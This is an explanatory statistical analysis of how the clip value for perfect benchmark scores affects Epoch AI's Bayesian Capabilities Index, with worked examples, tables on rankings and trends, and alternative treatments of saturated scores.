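These strict standards test only whether the draws represent the posterior accurately. Fits with clip values of 0.99 and 0.9999 could both pass every check and still give different estimates of an AI model's capability.

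### From raw draws to ECI scores

Epoch then converts every draw to the ECI scale, using the values of the two anchor models in that same draw:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) ÷ (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

Suppose that in one draw Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a raw capability of 1.0, GPT-5 has 3.5 and a third model has 6.0. The third model is 5.0 units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, twice the distance between the anchors, so its ECI in this draw is 170. In another draw, the three values are 1.2, 3.6 and 6.3, and the third model's ECI is 172.5. Its published score is the average over all draws.

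The anchor models come out at exactly 130 and 150 in every draw, but their uncertainty still affects the intervals of all the other models, because the distance between the anchors sets the scale. If GPT-5's raw capability in the first draw were 3.625 instead of 3.5, the third model's ECI would fall from 170 to about 168, with no change in its own raw capability. A model close to GPT-5 would move less. Anything that shifts an anchor's estimate, including the treatment of a perfect score, can therefore stretch or compress the whole scale.

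### Why Epoch changed, and how far the scores moved

Epoch wanted better-justified uncertainty ranges, and its 90% credible intervals improve on the original error bars because they have a definite probability attached. That probability is conditional on the clip value, however, because the fit treats the clipped score of 0.999 as an observed score.

Epoch's other aim is to compare AI models directly, which is simple once the draws exist. The probability that one model is ahead of another is the share of draws in which it is ahead, so 2,880 out of 4,000 draws would give a probability of 72%. Intervals alone can't give this number. Two models may both have wide intervals because the difficulty of a benchmark they share is uncertain, yet one may still be ahead in nearly every draw.

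Bogaart and colleagues reported that the new method did not notably change any leading model's score. Among models stronger than GPT-4, scores changed by about one ECI point on average. Epoch's September analysis found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so one point is less than a month's progress.

An average can hide larger changes, though. If ten models out of a hundred moved by 5.5 points and the other ninety by half a point, the average would still be one point. It also leaves out weaker models such as Baichuan2-13B, whose score fell by ten points between the 2025 data and December 2026, perhaps partly because of the new method. Comparing published scores from before and after the change can't isolate the new method's effect, because new benchmark results also change the scores. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in mid-September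 2026 and the November figure was 169, but those three points may reflect new results, the new method or both.

The average also compares the earlier method with only one version of the new one. Epoch had to choose a single clip value for that version, so a small average change does not rule out larger changes in scores under a different value.

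## Why a clipped perfect score has a large effect on the estimate

The beta likelihood depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%. On that scale, 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% are equally spaced, because each step reduces the distance tenfold. Moving the clip value from one of these to the next therefore changes the evidence substantially, even though the score hardly changes. This causes the sensitivity that Tim H reported.

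### The term that contains the clip value

Let the clip value be 1 − ε, so that ε is its distance from 100%. Epoch's clip value of 0.999 means that ε is 0.001. The logarithm of the beta density at this score is

log-likelihood = K + (μφ − 1) × ln(1 − ε) + ((1 − μ)φ − 1) × ln ε

Here K stands for terms that depend on the expected score μ and the precision φ but not on the clip value. The middle term is close to zero because ln(1 − ε) is only about −0.001. The last term matters most because ln ε is −4.6 for a clip value of 0.99, −6.9 for 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999, falling by another 2.3 with each tenfold cut in ε.

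To estimate an AI model's capability, the fit compares how well different capabilities explain its scores. Suppose one possible capability implies an expected score of μ₁ on the benchmark and a lower one implies μ₂. Cutting ε tenfold shifts the log-likelihood in favour of the higher capability by

2.3 × φ × (μ₁ − μ₂)

For a benchmark with a noise level of 0.1, φ is 24. If the expected scores are 95% and 90%, the shift is 2.3 × 24 × 0.05, or about 2.8. Changing the clip value from 0.999 to 0.9999 therefore, with no new data, makes the evidence for 95% over 90% about 16 times stronger.

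*Thinking Inside the Bounds* applies beta distributions to data on how people discount rewards. It warns that the way an analyst adjusts scores of zero can also have a large effect on the results, because the logarithm rises so steeply near 0.

### Why no clip value near 100% is neutral

The factor in front of ln ε, (1 − μ)φ − 1, is zero when the expected score is

μ = 1 − 1 ÷ φ

As ε shrinks, the density at the clip value falls towards zero if the expected score is below this threshold and grows without limit if it is above. *Robust estimation in beta regression via maximum Lq-likelihood* (2020) gives an equivalent condition for the density to be unbounded.

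With φ = 24, the threshold is an expected score of 95.8%. On ARC-AGI's curve, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, a model reaches that expected score at an ECI of 160.3. The table shows the density of a clipped perfect score at this ECI, a lower one and a higher one. Densities can exceed 1, and only their ratios within a column matter.

| ECI | Expected score | Density at 0.99 | Density at 0.999 | Density at 0.9999 |
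|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 155 | 88.2% | 0.67 | 0.012 | 0.00019 |
| 160.3 | 95.8% | 18 | 22 | 23 |
| 170 | 99.4% | 9.5 | 85 | 635 |

With a clip value of 0.99, the perfect score favours an ECI of 160.3 over 155 by a factor of about 27. The factor is about 1,800 with 0.999 and 120,000 with 0.9999. An ECI of 160.3 also fits the perfect score better than 170 does when the clip value is 0.99, but worse when it is 0.999.

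The results keep changing as the clip value approaches 1, because there is no sensible result at exactly 1 for them to converge to. Moving the clip value closer to 1 therefore doesn't make the calculation more accurate, as a closer approximation normally would.

Schröder and Rahmann (2017) demonstrated the problem with 20 invented observations in *A hybrid parameter estimation algorithm for beta mixtures*. Ten observations were exactly zero and the others ran from 0.01 to 0.10. They replaced the zeros with various numbers below 0.01 and fitted a beta distribution each time. The estimates of its two parameters depended strongly on which number they used.

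### A worked example

Suppose an AI model has a perfect score on ARC-AGI, whose noise level is 0.1. It also scores 50% on three benchmarks, each with a difficulty of 155 and the same slope and noise level as ARC-AGI. These three scores alone place it at an ECI of 155, where its expected score on ARC-AGI is 88%.

The table shows the ECI that best fits the perfect score alone and the ECI that best fits all four scores. These illustrative figures are not Epoch's results. The calculation holds every benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise fixed and uses the peak of the likelihood, whereas Epoch publishes the posterior average.

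| Clip value | Perfect score alone | All four scores | Change from 155 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.99 | 162.7 | 156.1 | +1.1 |
| 0.999 | 166.5 | 157.0 | +2.0 |
| 0.9999 | 168.8 | 157.7 | +2.7 |

The capability that best fits the perfect score alone is about 17, 21 or 23 points above ARC-AGI's difficulty, depending on the clip value. The other three scores keep the estimate lower, but it still moves by 1.6 points between the lowest and highest clip values. With least squares, the perfect score would have raised the estimate by about 0.3 points at any of the three clip values.

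Clip values even closer to 100% raise the estimate further. The perfect score adds 3.4 points with a clip value of 0.99999 and 3.9 with 0.999999. The increases get smaller but never stop. Keeping this model's estimate at 155 would require clipping the perfect score to about 0.90. That number would be different for another model, and clipping every score at 0.90 would discard many real differences between strong models.

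Each score of 50% favours an ECI of 155 over 160.3 by a factor of about 30, so two such scores favour it by about 900 and three by about 27,000. A perfect score entered as 0.999 favours 160.3 over 155 by a factor of 1,800, which outweighs two scores of 50%. Entered as 0.9999, it outweighs all three.

### How much information a saturated benchmark carries

A perfect score on an actual test provides little information about how capable a model is, which makes these results counterintuitive. On a test of 25 independent questions, the equivalent of a noise level of 0.1, a model with an 88% chance of answering each question correctly would get a perfect score about 4% of the time, and a model with a 95.8% chance would do so about 35% of the time. A perfect score is therefore about 8 times as likely for the stronger model, whereas under the beta distribution with Epoch's clip value the factor is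 1,800.

A clipped perfect score has a large effect on the estimate because the beta distribution treats scores as exact measurements. On a 25-question test, the highest score below 100% is 96%, so a perfect score is consistent with any ability from fairly strong to unlimited. The beta distribution, however, treats the clipped score of 99.9% as different from 99.8% or 99.99%. If a model's expected score is 88%, the distribution gives it about a 1 in 230,000 chance of scoring above 99.9%.

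Statisticians measure the information a single score carries about a model's capability as roughly one divided by the square of the margin of error, so halving the margin quadruples the information. The next table gives the information at high expected scores as a percentage of its value at an expected score of 50%. The last column assumes equal noise everywhere on the scale, as least squares effectively does.

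| Expected score | Beta distribution, noise 0.1 | Test of 25 questions | Equal noise everywhere |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 95% | 27% | 19% | 4% |
| 99% | 17% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 16% | 0.4% | less than 0.01% |

As the expected score approaches 100%, the information almost disappears for the 25-question test but levels off at about 16% for the beta distribution. The remaining information comes from score differences too small for any real benchmark to measure. At an expected score of 99.9%, about two thirds of the scores that the beta distribution generates are within a billionth of 100%.

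Schröder and Rahmann note that a beta distribution has zero probability of producing exactly 0 or 1. When these values appear in real data, either the beta distribution is the wrong description or the measurements have limited precision. Limited precision is probably the main reason for perfect benchmark scores, since a benchmark has a limited number of questions. Clipping a perfect score to 99.9% doesn't account for this, so the fit leads to a stronger conclusion than the benchmark can support.

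A perfect score should still have some influence on the estimate, but its weight should depend on the benchmark, including how many questions it has, rather than on a clip value shared by all benchmarks.

### When the effect is large and when it is small

The effect of a perfect score depends mainly on how many other informative scores the model has, how noisy the benchmark is, and how surprising the perfect score is. The following table shows how much the perfect score or scores would move the estimate if we changed one feature of the worked example at a time.

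| Version of the example | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original example | +1.1 | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| Four scores of 50% instead of three | +0.9 | +1.6 | +2.2 |
| Ten scores of 50% instead of three | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| Two perfect scores instead of one | +1.9 | +3.2 | +4.2 |
| Noise of 0.2 on ARC-AGI | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Noise of 0.05 on ARC-AGI | +3.1 | +5.1 | +6.7 |
| Other scores place the model at 145 | +5.5 | +8.1 | +10.7 |
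| Other scores place the model at 170 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Scores in the middle range limit the effect because they constrain the estimate. The second row, with four such scores, is the closest to the minimum that Epoch AI requires. With ten such scores, the gap between the estimates at the lowest and highest clip values shrinks to 0.7 points. But the average test-taker in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* has only about six scores in total.

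The noise level determines φ, which multiplies the effect of the clip value. With a noise level of 0.2, φ is about 5, and cutting ε tenfold raises the likelihood of an expected score of 95% relative to 90% by a factor of 1.8. With a noise level of 0.05, φ is 99, and the factor is about 90,000. The estimate is therefore most sensitive to the clip value on the benchmarks whose other scores fit the curve best.

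The last two rows show that the effect depends on how unexpected the perfect score is. A model with an ECI of 145 has an expected score of 48% on ARC-AGI, so a perfect score would be an extreme outlier. *Robust beta regression through the logit transformation* (2022) describes maximum likelihood, the usual method for fitting beta distributions, as highly sensitive to outliers. *Robust estimation in beta regression via maximum Lq-likelihood* gives an example from data on companies' insurance costs, where three unusual companies had a disproportionate effect on the fitted curves.

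A surprising perfect score could come from a specialised model. Epoch AI acknowledges that the index may overestimate models optimised for particular benchmarks. If such a model reaches 100% on one benchmark and does much worse on others, the clip value affects the size of the overestimate.

At an ECI of 170, by contrast, the model's expected score on ARC-AGI is 99.4%, and the perfect score has little effect on the estimate, lowering it slightly. The clipped score of 99.9% fits best at an ECI of 166.5, so it is a little lower than the distribution predicts for a stronger model. The intuition about saturated benchmarks therefore holds when a model's other scores already place it far above the benchmark. The clip value has the most influence on models that reach 100% earlier than their other results suggest.

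### Effects on the benchmark's own estimates

The worked example holds ARC-AGI's difficulty, slope and noise fixed, but the real fit estimates them together with the models' capabilities. A surprising perfect score can therefore raise the model's estimated capability, lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty, or increase the benchmark's estimated slope or noise. Usually several of these estimates change at once, so the effect on the model's own capability estimate may be smaller than in the example. The changes to the benchmark's estimates also affect the capability estimates of other models.

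A lower estimate of difficulty would reduce the ECI estimates of other models that took the same benchmark. For example, a score of 60% on ARC-AGI corresponds to an ECI of 147.3 at the published difficulty of 145.4. If the fit lowered the difficulty by one point, the same score would correspond to an ECI of 146.3. A higher clip value could therefore raise the estimate for the model with the perfect score and lower the estimates for its competitors.

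A steeper slope would make a perfect score less surprising, but it would also move the estimates for other models closer together. If ARC-AGI's slope were 0.30 instead of 0.21, a model with an ECI of 155 would have an expected score of 95% instead of 88%. Scores of 80% and 20% would then correspond to ECIs 4.6 points above and below the benchmark's difficulty, instead of 6.6.

A higher noise estimate can account for much of the gap between a perfect score and the score the curve predicts. For a model with an ECI of 155, doubling ARC-AGI's noise level from 0.1 to 0.2 would make a perfect score entered as 0.999 about 2,000 times more likely. It would also make scores close to the curve less likely, and about ten scores of 50%, each exactly where the curve predicts, would cancel the gain. With a clip value of 0.99, three or four such scores would be enough, and with 0.9999 it would take about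 sixteen. On a benchmark with few results, one unexpected perfect score could therefore raise the noise estimate considerably, although the prior limits this. The benchmark would then count for less in the estimates of all the models tested on it.

The choice of clipping constant had a large effect in an analysis of children's reading scores. Kosmidis and Zeileis (2024), in *Extended-support beta regression for [0,1] responses*, reanalysed data on 44 children, 13 of whom had the highest possible score on a test of reading accuracy, to see whether the relationship between IQ and reading differed between children with and without dyslexia. The evidence for a difference ranged from weak to strong depending on the constant used to move the scores away from 0 and 1, and it became weaker as the adjusted scores got closer to the real ones. A plausible reason is that more extreme values raised the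 model's estimate of the noise, which weakened the evidence from all the children.

Errors in a benchmark can make a perfect score more surprising than it should be. Suppose faulty questions keep most strong models at about 95%. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that fitting a curve that rises to 100% can then make a saturated benchmark look extremely difficult. A model that scored 100%, perhaps by guessing the expected answers to the faulty questions, would look far stronger than the others. Epoch corrects for known error rates, but not for unknown ones.

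Clipping at the bottom works the same way in reverse. A score of 0% lowers the model's estimate and raises the benchmark's estimated difficulty, and both effects grow as the lower limit gets closer to zero. Ho and colleagues suspected that their least-squares fit overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most models scored near 0% on them, where the curve is flat. Clipped zeros could worsen this overestimate in the Bayesian version.

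### Effects through the anchor models

A perfect score for either of the two anchor models would rescale every other distance on the index, because the gap between the anchors is always fixed at 20 points.

If a perfect score raised GPT-5 by 2.0 points, as in the worked example with Epoch's clip value, the anchors would be 22 old points apart instead of 20. A model 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an ECI of 174, would then be 44 × 20 ÷ 22, or 40, points above it, so its ECI would fall to 170 although its own results had not changed. A weak model's ECI would rise from 92 to about 95.5.

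With a clip value of 0.99, GPT-5 would rise by only 1.1 points, and the strong model would have an ECI of 171.7. Choosing between 0.99 and 0.999 would therefore change the strong model's ECI by 1.7 points, even if that model had no perfect score. A perfect score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would stretch the scale instead. If the score raised that anchor by 2.0 points, the strong model would have an ECI of about 177.

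Another model's perfect score can also move an anchor, by changing the estimated difficulty, slope or noise of a benchmark that both models took.

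## What the November 2026 analysis found and how much it matters

Tim H published his analysis on his own website, and his LessWrong post of 17 November 2026 contains only a title and a link to the analysis. According to the title, the new Bayesian index is sensitive to how Epoch AI clips scores of 100%. The title includes no figures or model names, so only this general claim can be credited to him here. The shifts of one, two and five ECI points considered below are hypothetical, not his results.

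The claim is consistent with the formula for the beta likelihood, but how far Epoch's published scores would move can't be calculated from the formula alone. The size of the change depends on which AI models have perfect scores and how surprising those scores are.

The post had no comments on the day it appeared, and Epoch AI does not seem to have replied publicly by early December. On 1 December, Epoch's documentation still gave the same clipping limits without explaining why they were chosen. Only two weeks had passed, so the lack of a reply is not good evidence that Epoch disagrees.

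### Differences between the leading models

Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6 Astra by five points, 174 to 169, when Bogaart and colleagues announced the record on 11 November. A week later, the top two models were Fable 5.2 and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong. If the other scores had not changed, GPT-6.2 Astra must have scored above 169, so the gap between first and second place was less than five points unless GPT-6.2 Astra scored 179 or more.

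Whether a shift in ECI scores matters depends on both the gap between the models' scores and the uncertainty in those scores. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. They don't give the ECI gaps behind these probabilities, but the gaps can be roughly estimated.

In September, the 90% intervals of the leading models were about six points wide. A 90% interval on a bell curve spans about 3.3 standard deviations, so each model's score had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. If the errors of two models were independent, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. The models took many of the same benchmarks, so their errors are partly shared, which lowers that figure; 2 is a reasonable guess. A probability of 72%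 then corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 points, and 99% to a lead of about 4.7.

The second figure looks plausible. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in September, five points below GPT-6 Astra's November score.

The table shows how each probability would change if a different clip value reduced the lead by one, two or five points. The starting probability for Fable 5.2 against GPT-6 Astra is an estimate from the five-point gap, and Epoch published the other two.

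| Comparison | No shift | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6 Astra | 99% | 98% | 93% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 | 99% | 97% | 91% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra ahead of Opus 5.5 | 72% | 53% | 34% | 3% |

A one-point shift would make the comparison with Opus 5.5 nearly even, and a two-point shift would reverse the order. The other two leads would hold after a two-point shift but not a five-point one. One extra point for GPT-6 Astra would instead raise the 72% to 86%.

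These results depend on a standard deviation of 2, which is a guess. If the standard deviation were 1, a 72% probability would mean a lead of only 0.6 points, and a one-point shift would put Opus 5.5 ahead.

The clip value changes a comparison between two models only if it affects their estimates differently. If GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 both had a perfect score on the same benchmark, a higher clip value would probably raise both estimates, and much of the effect on the comparison would cancel out. The comparison is most sensitive to the clip value when only one of the two models has a perfect score.

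GPT-6 Astra could be such a model, because at least one model has a perfect score on FrontierMath Tier 4 and Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's separate index for mathematics. A clipped perfect score could have contributed to the three-point rise in its general score between September and November. However, the change of method barely moved the leading models' scores, so new benchmark results probably explain most of the rise.

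Below the top few places, many models have almost the same score. In Epoch AI's September data, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 161.0 and 162.5. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 154.1. A gain of one point would have moved it past at least six other models, a gain of two past eight, and a gain of five past 17. These models' intervals overlap heavily, so exact ranks in this part of the list mean little even without the problem of perfect scores.

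### Effects on the trend

The best score on the index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. At the faster rate, one ECI point equals about 26 days of progress, two points equal 52 days, and five points equal more than four months.

Both rates come from data that Epoch AI published before it changed its method. The least-squares fit hardly reacted to the difference between 99.9% and 100%, so clipped perfect scores can't explain the gap between the two rates. For the same reason, they can't explain the acceleration found in an earlier Epoch AI analysis. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. It also cited a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in METR's time horizon, a separate measure.

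Shifting recent scores would change the rate somewhat. A straight line through the 13 record-setting reasoning models in the September data rises by 14.2 points a year, which matches Epoch's figure. The next table shows the slope after raising the score of only the newest of these models, Claude Fable 5, or the scores of all four of these models that came out in 2026.

| Scores raised | 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
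|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5 only | 14.4 | 14.6 | 15.3 |
| All four models from 2026 | 14.9 | 15.5 | 17.6 |

Lowering all four scores by five points would reduce the slope to 10.8, still well above 6. A shift of this size would therefore not change the conclusion that reasoning models have improved faster.

Claims about a single new model are easier to overturn. Bogaart and colleagues noted that Fable 5.2 scored above what the trend before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. They raised this alongside the question of whether AI is now speeding up AI research, but cautioned that Fable 5.2 is only one data point. Extending the line from the September data gives about 168 for 9 November, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. The model scored six points higher. If its score were one or two points lower, it would still be clearly above the line, but if it were five points lower, it would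 be almost on it.

Estimates of how far one developer is behind another can also change abruptly. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 16 July 2026 and scored 157.3. The first model to reach that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, 133 days earlier. If Kimi K3's score were one point higher, the delay would stay the same. If it were two points higher, the first model to have reached that level would be GPT-5.5 Pro, and the delay would fall to 84 days. If it were five points higher, the delay would be 37 days.

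People have also bet on the score in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which has separate outcomes for 170 to 175 and 175 to 180. Fable 5.2 is one point below 175. The market pays out on the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026, and its rules generally accept scores from a revised method. If no other model passes 175 first, a new clip value alone could decide the result, although the person who settles the market may adjust scores whose meaning has changed.

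### What a credible interval leaves out

Epoch publishes a 90% credible interval with each score, which gives the range of plausible capabilities if the clip value is 0.999 and the rest of the statistical model is right. A fit with a clip value of 0.99 would produce another interval, with a different centre and possibly a different width. The published interval therefore doesn't account for uncertainty about the clip value, even though a shift of one or two points would usually fall within it.

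For some models, a small shift would move the score outside its published uncertainty interval. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 in September, with an interval from 148.6 to 150.8, so a two-point increase would be enough. Claude Fable 5's interval was wider, from 159.3 to 165.8, and its score would stay inside after a two-point increase but not after a five-point increase. These intervals come from the earlier method, but the same reasoning applies to the new ones.

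If several clip values seemed equally reasonable, statisticians could combine the fits. The total uncertainty would then have two parts:

total variance = average variance within the fits + variance between the fits' estimates

Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 1.8 points in each fit, which gives a 90% interval 5.9 points wide. In the worked example with one perfect score, the three clip values gave estimates of 156.1, 157.0 and 157.7, and combining the three fits would widen the interval only to 6.3 points. In the version where the perfect score was an extreme outlier, the three estimates spanned 5.2 points, and the combined interval would be 9.2 points wide.

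So the interval may be nearly right for most models and far too narrow for a few. Readers can't tell from the interval which models those are, because a model with a surprising perfect score can have an interval just as wide as a model without one.

The combined interval would also depend on which clip values Epoch included and how much weight it gave to each. Epoch can't use benchmark results to make these choices, because a model that answered every question correctly has the same results whether Epoch enters its score as 0.99 or 0.9999.

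The Bayesian fit can't meaningfully estimate the clip value the way Epoch has it estimate other unknowns, such as the noise of each benchmark. Unlike the noise level, which describes how scores arise, the clip value changes the scores themselves, so the fit would have to compare the likelihoods of different invented scores. When a model's expected score is high enough, the beta density keeps growing as the clipped score approaches 100%. The fit would therefore tend toward ever more extreme clip values because of the shape of the beta distribution, rather than any evidence about the model.

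A one-point change from a new clip value would be about as large as a normal revision from updated data. For example, Gemini 3 Pro had a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, in the data behind Epoch's earlier analysis of the trend. By September, its score was 153.1, and its interval had narrowed to 151.3 to 155.1. Unlike a new clip value, new benchmark results add information, which tends to narrow the interval.

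If the clip value is too high, every model with a surprising perfect score is likely to get too high an estimate. Averaging over many such models would not remove the error, because their estimates would tend to be wrong in the same direction. This matters for a trend line through the best models, since they are the most likely to have perfect scores.

### How far the scale itself depends on assumptions

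The clip value is one of several choices that affect the distances between models. *General capability*, the forum post that objects to the index's equal intervals, compares the index with other measures of ability. According to the post, Elo ratings have a real meaning because a given gap always corresponds to the same chance of winning. One unit of ability might raise that chance from 50% to 73%, and a second unit to 88%. But these units only describe the chance of beating an opponent. The ECI resembles IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

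The post also argues that the supply of benchmarks depends on AI progress, because researchers tend to write new tests that are difficult but not impossible for current models. A score that summarises performance on these tests may therefore give a distorted picture of general capability.

Replacing the logistic curve is one way to examine the first objection. For ARC-AGI, the table compares the logistic curve with the cumulative bell curve, which statisticians also use in item response theory, and with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. All three are equally steep in the middle. The figures show how many ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty a model must be to reach each expected score.

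| Expected score | Logistic curve | Cumulative bell curve | Straight line |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 6.6 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| 95% | 14.0 | 12.5 | 8.6 |
| 99.9% | 32.9 | 23.5 | 9.5 |

The logistic curve and the straight line agree almost exactly at 60%, but they differ by more than 20 points at 99.9%. On the logistic curve, a model that scores 95% is 7.4 points ahead of one that scores 80%, compared with only 2.9 points on the straight line. Perfect scores therefore have the most influence where the choice of curve matters most. Agreeing on a clip value would not solve this problem, because the position that value implies on the scale depends on a part of the curve that few results can test.

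Refitting the whole index with other curves would show how much this matters in practice. A refit would probably change individual scores and some close rankings but preserve the broad order and the steady rise over time. On a single benchmark, a higher score means higher capability under any of the three curves. Each model in the index must also have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, where the curves differ less. The gap between a weak model such as Baichuan2-13B and Fable 5.2 is the sum of many smaller gaps, most of which some benchmark measures near the middle of its curve, so an error at the top of one benchmark should have little effect on the total.

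This reply is convincing about the order of the models but less convincing about the distances between them. The fit assumes that the same type of curve relates capability to score on easy and hard benchmarks, but there is no obvious reason why success at chess puzzles and science questions should depend on capability in exactly the same way. If the curves of harder benchmarks differed systematically from those of easier ones, the error would build up along the scale instead of averaging out.

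For example, suppose we stretched the ECI scale above 150 by a fifth. A benchmark with a difficulty of 160 would move to 162, and its curve would become less steep above 150 to match. All expected scores and the ranking would stay the same. But Fable 5.2 would have an ECI of about 179 instead of 174, and progress since GPT-5 would appear to be about 17 points a year instead of 14. The results alone can't rule out this stretched scale, but Epoch's fit excludes it by requiring every benchmark to follow an ordinary logistic curve.

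*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a similar problem in real data. Zhu estimated the quality of AI models from 4,605 benchmark scores and used the estimates to calculate how fast prices fall for a given level of quality. The main result was a fall of 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. Zhu then left out benchmarks flagged because models may have seen the answers during training. This barely changed the ranking of models: the two rankings had an agreement of 0.998, where 1 means identical. But the estimated rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of the original figure.

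Zhu explains that the exclusion changed the spacing of the quality scale but not its order. He did not test clipping, and the quality index in the study is not the ECI. Still, the result shows that a stable ranking is weak evidence of a stable scale. The clip value could likewise have little effect on which model leads the index and a larger effect on calculations that use the distances between scores, such as rates of progress.

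### Domain scores and Anthropic's version

The problem affects Epoch's domain-specific scores less. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the calculation takes each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the Bayesian fit, then estimates models' capabilities in the domain with the older least-squares method. A perfect score therefore has little direct effect on a model's domain score, but it can affect it indirectly by changing the difficulty or slope that the Bayesian fit assigns to a benchmark. The cybersecurity index avoids most of this indirect effect because it starts from a separate least-squares fit.

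Calculating general and mathematics scores with different methods can produce odd comparisons. If a model gets a surprising perfect score in mathematics, the Bayesian fit might raise its general ECI by two points while the least-squares step hardly changes its mathematics score. The perfect result would then make the model look weaker in mathematics relative to its general ability. This effect could be noticeable because the gaps between scores can be only a few points. In September, before the change, Lee reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics, 164 in software engineering and 166 overall.

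Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, the AECI, and publishes the results in system cards, which describe a model's capabilities and safety tests. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports that the AECI first appeared with Claude Mythos Preview and combines Epoch's method with results from Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic showed the scores only in a plot, so the post uses values read off that plot to relate the AECI to METR's time horizon.

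The Epoch AI entry in a set of online notes on Anthropic's evaluations describes the AECI as an adaptation of Epoch's code that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks with the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

The entry *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the AECI among the evaluations for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards more capable models require. Anthropic uses the index to track how capabilities grow over time. The method can score a model from any subset of the benchmarks and shows which benchmarks have become too easy to be informative about a model.

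It is unclear whether Anthropic has published how the AECI treats perfect scores, and Tim H's finding may not apply to it. The post on time horizons covers Claude Opus 4.7, which came out in April 2026, so the AECI existed more than six months before Epoch adopted the Bayesian method. Anthropic probably began with the least-squares version, in which the clip value hardly matters.

If Anthropic has since switched to a beta likelihood, the effect could be smaller or larger than in Epoch's index. A model with results on hundreds of benchmarks would probably have many mid-range scores, which would limit the influence of a single perfect score. But so few results connect the internal and public benchmarks that a perfect score on a connecting benchmark could shift Anthropic's models relative to all the others.

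## Other ways to treat perfect scores

Epoch's fixed clip value gives a perfect score the same weight on a benchmark with 41 problems as on one with 16,000. Statisticians in psychology, economics and political science often work with data that pile up at 0% or 100%, and have developed several alternatives. Some of these methods use the number of questions, and others give a score of exactly 100% its own probability.

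The earlier worked example allows a rough comparison. In it, three scores of 50% place an AI model at an ECI of 155, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI raises that estimate by 2.0 points with Epoch's clip value. The shifts below come from changing only how the perfect score is treated. They are illustrative, because finding how far published scores would move requires refitting the whole index.

### A clip value that depends on the number of questions

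Smithson and Verkuilen, in *A better lemon squeezer?* (2006), helped to popularise beta distributions in psychology. They also proposed a simple way to keep scores away from 0 and 1:

adjusted score = (y × (n − 1) + 0.5) ÷ n

On a benchmark with n questions, the formula changes a perfect score to 1 − 0.5 ÷ n, half a question short of 100%. It also pulls other scores slightly towards 50%. For example, a score of 44 out of 45 becomes 96.7% instead of 97.8%.

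| Questions | Perfect score becomes | Shift in the worked example |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 25 | 0.98 | +0.8 |
| 45 | 0.989 | +1.1 |
| 500 | 0.999 | +2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.9995 | +2.2 |
| 16,000 | 0.99997 | +3.0 |

By this formula, Epoch's clip value is equivalent to assuming that every benchmark has 500 questions. That overstates the evidence from small benchmarks such as the 45-question OTIS Mock AIME, which are also the most likely to have perfect scores.

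Setting n to the number of questions is an adaptation, however. *Beta Regression in R* defines n as the sample size, which for the index would be the number of benchmark scores. The 1,324 scores in the original paper would give a clip value of 0.9996 for every benchmark, and that value would rise slightly whenever Epoch added results.

The adapted version needs only the number of questions in each benchmark, but the 0.5 in the formula is still a convention. On a 500-question benchmark, replacing it with 1 would lower the shift from 2.0 to 1.7 points, and replacing it with 0.25 would raise it to 2.2. The fit also treats the adjusted score as an exact measurement.

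Moving from least squares to a beta distribution with adjusted scores can make estimates worse. *Ordered Beta Regression* (Kubinec, 2022) tested the original adjustment on simulated data that always included some 0s and 1s. The adjusted beta model's 90% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time, compared with 68% for ordinary least squares. Kubinec generated the data from his own model, which favours that model but gives least squares no obvious advantage over the adjusted beta model. The result may exaggerate the danger for the ECI, where perfect scores are rare.

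### Counting right answers

A benchmark score usually starts as a number of right answers, and a fit can use that number directly. If an AI model has the same probability μ of answering each of n questions correctly, and the answers are independent, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. The probability of a perfect score is

μ × μ × … × μ = μⁿ

This is an ordinary probability for any μ, so the perfect score can be used without replacing it. The probability approaches 1 as capability rises, so a perfect score never counts against a very strong model. In the worked example, a perfect score on 25 questions raises the estimate by 0.7 points.

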